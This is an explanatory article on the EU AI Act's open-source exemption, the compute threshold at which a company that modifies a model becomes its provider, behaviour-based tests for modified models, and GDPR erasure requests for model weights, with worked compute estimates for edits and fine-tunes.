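Perplexity's fine-tuning changed what R1 would discuss, and compressing the fine-tuned model changed that again. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that alters someone else's model can become legally responsible for the result, depending mainly on how much computing the change took. The Act also reduces the duties of developers who release models under open licences. Officials have therefore had to decide both what makes a model open and which modifications make a company responsible.

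The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which include most large language models, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets those duties. Their rule of thumb is that a model that can generate language is general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

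The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Lawmakers also amended the Act in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that October, lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026), the amendment changed the dates for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

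### The open-source exemption

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release a model under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. The European Commission interprets the freedom to modify as the right of anyone "to freely make alterations to the model", without payment or other restrictions.

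A licence does not count as open if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a further licence once a product has a certain number of users. Developers also lose the exemption if they charge for the model or offer it only on their own website with paid advertisements, but they may still sell optional support.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
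|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

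The last column covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes this of a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The exemption therefore excludes the most capable models, which Seger and colleagues thought might be too dangerous to open-source.

None of these conditions requires a developer to publish the training data or the training code. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, calls the Act's definition minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the data nor a practical way to replicate the model. The Open Source AI Definition also lets developers withhold some data, but it requires detailed information about the training data. The Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Developers of closed models must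 publish this summary too, so it is not a condition of being open.

The Commission keeps the copyright and training-data summary duties for open models because an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the data used to train them. Heron, the hypothetical model with open weights and undisclosed data, could therefore qualify for the exemption although it doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. But if the company offered Heron in the EU, it would have to publish a summary of the training data.

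The guidelines also allow some restrictions on use, whereas the Initiative requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. The Commission accepts licence terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and don't discriminate.

The guidelines require the weights and the accompanying information to be in a format that "enables access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model". A model locked against editing, as Youssef and colleagues proposed, would arguably fail this condition if the developer kept the key, even under a licence that permitted every change. But the guidelines don't discuss such locks or set a standard for how easy an edit must be.

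### Becoming a provider by changing a model

The Act places most duties on a model's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. It does not specify when someone else who changes the model becomes the provider of the new version. According to the European Commission, this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for the computing used in the modification is one third of that used to train the original model.

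Few modifiers will reach the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify existing models and that small modifications should not burden them unduly. A business that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the business must also notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models.

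The Commission treats everything a provider does after the main pretraining run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider's own later changes do not create a new model. The smaller Apertus 1.5 would therefore be the same model as version 1.0, despite roughly 4 trillion tokens of training on top of the original 15 trillion. If outsiders had done this additional training, they would have used about 27% of the original computing, assuming each token took the same amount. That is below the threshold for a significant change, which is odd for a change large enough to count as retraining.

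When a customer pays to fine-tune a hosted model, it is less clear whether the customer or the model's owner has modified it. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor, which would usually suggest that the owner is the modifier.

### A name, a fine-tune and a longer training run

For ordinary transformers, the Commission's guidelines give an approximate formula for the number of operations used in training:

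$$C \approx 6PD$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. If a model with 8 billion weights took $10^{24}$ operations to train, then by this formula its developer used about 21 trillion tokens. The threshold is a third of $10^{24}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which corresponds to about 6.9 trillion tokens of further training.

Someone who corrects the prime minister's name with ROME needs at most 20 steps on a few short texts, so 10,000 tokens is a generous estimate. A company might fine-tune the model on 45 billion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's post-training data, or continue training it on 8 trillion.

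| Change | Tokens | Operations | Share of original training | Above the threshold? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Correct one fact | 10,000 | $4.8 \times 10^{14}$ | 0.00000005% | No |
| Fine-tune | 45 billion | $2.2 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.2% | No |
| Continue training | 8 trillion | $3.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 38% | Yes |

Reaching the threshold would take about 700 million single-fact edits. Processing the 44 million tokens of sample text that MEMIT usually uses would add only about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations.

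If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the original model's training took, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of $10^{23}$ operations for an ordinary model, or a third of $10^{25}$ for one with systemic risk. In this example the threshold would fall by a factor of ten, to about 690 billion tokens. The fine-tune would still be well below it, but a developer who publishes the details of a training run lets others modify the model more without taking on duties.

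### Small edits with large effects

The Commission calls the amount of computing an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and it is a worse proxy for what a modification does. Abliterating the Qwen model that Ko tested and compressing R1 1776 took no further training and negligible computing, but each changed the model's behaviour a good deal.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission, suggest measuring behaviour directly. They would test the original and the altered model on many tasks, give each a level for several broad capabilities, and add up the differences:

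$$d = \sum_i |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

where $C_{o,i}$ is the original model's level for capability $i$ and $C_{a,i}$ is the altered model's. Regulators could treat the altered model as new if $d$ exceeded some limit, which the study leaves them to choose.

This measure should detect the collapse that follows many ROME edits. But it would miss a planted falsehood, which doesn't affect general capabilities. It would probably also miss the changes in R1 1776, if Perplexity was right that the model's mathematics and reasoning were as good as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. As an alternative, they propose comparing the two models' answers question by question, which can reveal a narrow change if the test includes questions that the change affects.

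They also doubt that developers could plan for modifications, because nobody can reliably predict the effects of fine-tuning, or of most editing and unlearning, before seeing the new data. They want experiments to establish how well the amount of computing used predicts changes in behaviour, though they don't reject it as a measure.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third threshold, which the Commission had already proposed in a consultation draft, and adding a brief assessment of a change's likely consequences. Someone who fine-tuned a model on hate speech could then become its provider, even if the fine-tuning took very little computing. So could someone who connected a model to a nuclear oversight agency's documents, although retrieval doesn't change the weights. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive usually wouldn't make someone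 its provider.

Hacker and Holweg rightly worry that otherwise nobody would have to assess a dangerous modification, since the original developer did not make it and the modifier would have no duties. Their remedy is harder to apply than a token count, however, and they concede that testing every fine-tune thoroughly would overburden many businesses. A brief assessment would be less of a burden, but it may miss the unexpected changes in behaviour that are one reason they distrust the threshold.

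The Act covers some of these cases through its rules on AI systems, the finished products in which people use models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that moving a system into a high-risk area can bring new duties. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to assess a few job candidates. In their reading, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not changed the model. But they do not think a chatbot is high-risk merely because someone has trained it to produce hate speech, so these rules would still leave some cases uncovered.

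### Requests to erase personal data

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people ask a company to erase or correct personal data about them. Such a request applies to a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data. *Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (2024) quotes the thesis that language models store no personal data, so requests can concern only a system's inputs and outputs. On that view, a company could answer a request by filtering outputs, without changing the weights.

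The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, did not accept this as a general rule. Its *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities should judge each case. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* explains that a model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or that such data would appear in its output.

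The owner of a hosted model could argue that an output filter and limits on access make both unlikely. The developer of an open-weight model can hardly argue this, because recipients can switch the filter off. Unlearning might not satisfy the test either, since Deeb and Roger recovered most of the facts it had apparently removed.

The opinion mentions both approaches but does not settle which one an erasure request requires, so companies cannot be sure that a filter will be enough. According to the IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, the measures the opinion suggests include output filters, unlearning to deal with memorised data, and techniques that remove or suppress personal data after training. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that offering this last kind goes beyond the rights in the GDPR.

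Regulators can demand more if a developer broke the law when training the model. The law firm CMS's summary, *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, lists fines, temporary limits on processing, erasure of part or all of the dataset, and an order to retrain the model. But Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* explains that the original breach should not make later use of the model unlawful if the developer has since made the model anonymous.

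The AI Act guidelines are more lenient about older models. The European Commission does not require developers to retrain or unlearn models that were on the market before August 2025 if doing so is impossible, or if information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately burdensome to retrieve. Developers must disclose and justify such cases. But the guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so they would not excuse a developer from an order under data protection law.
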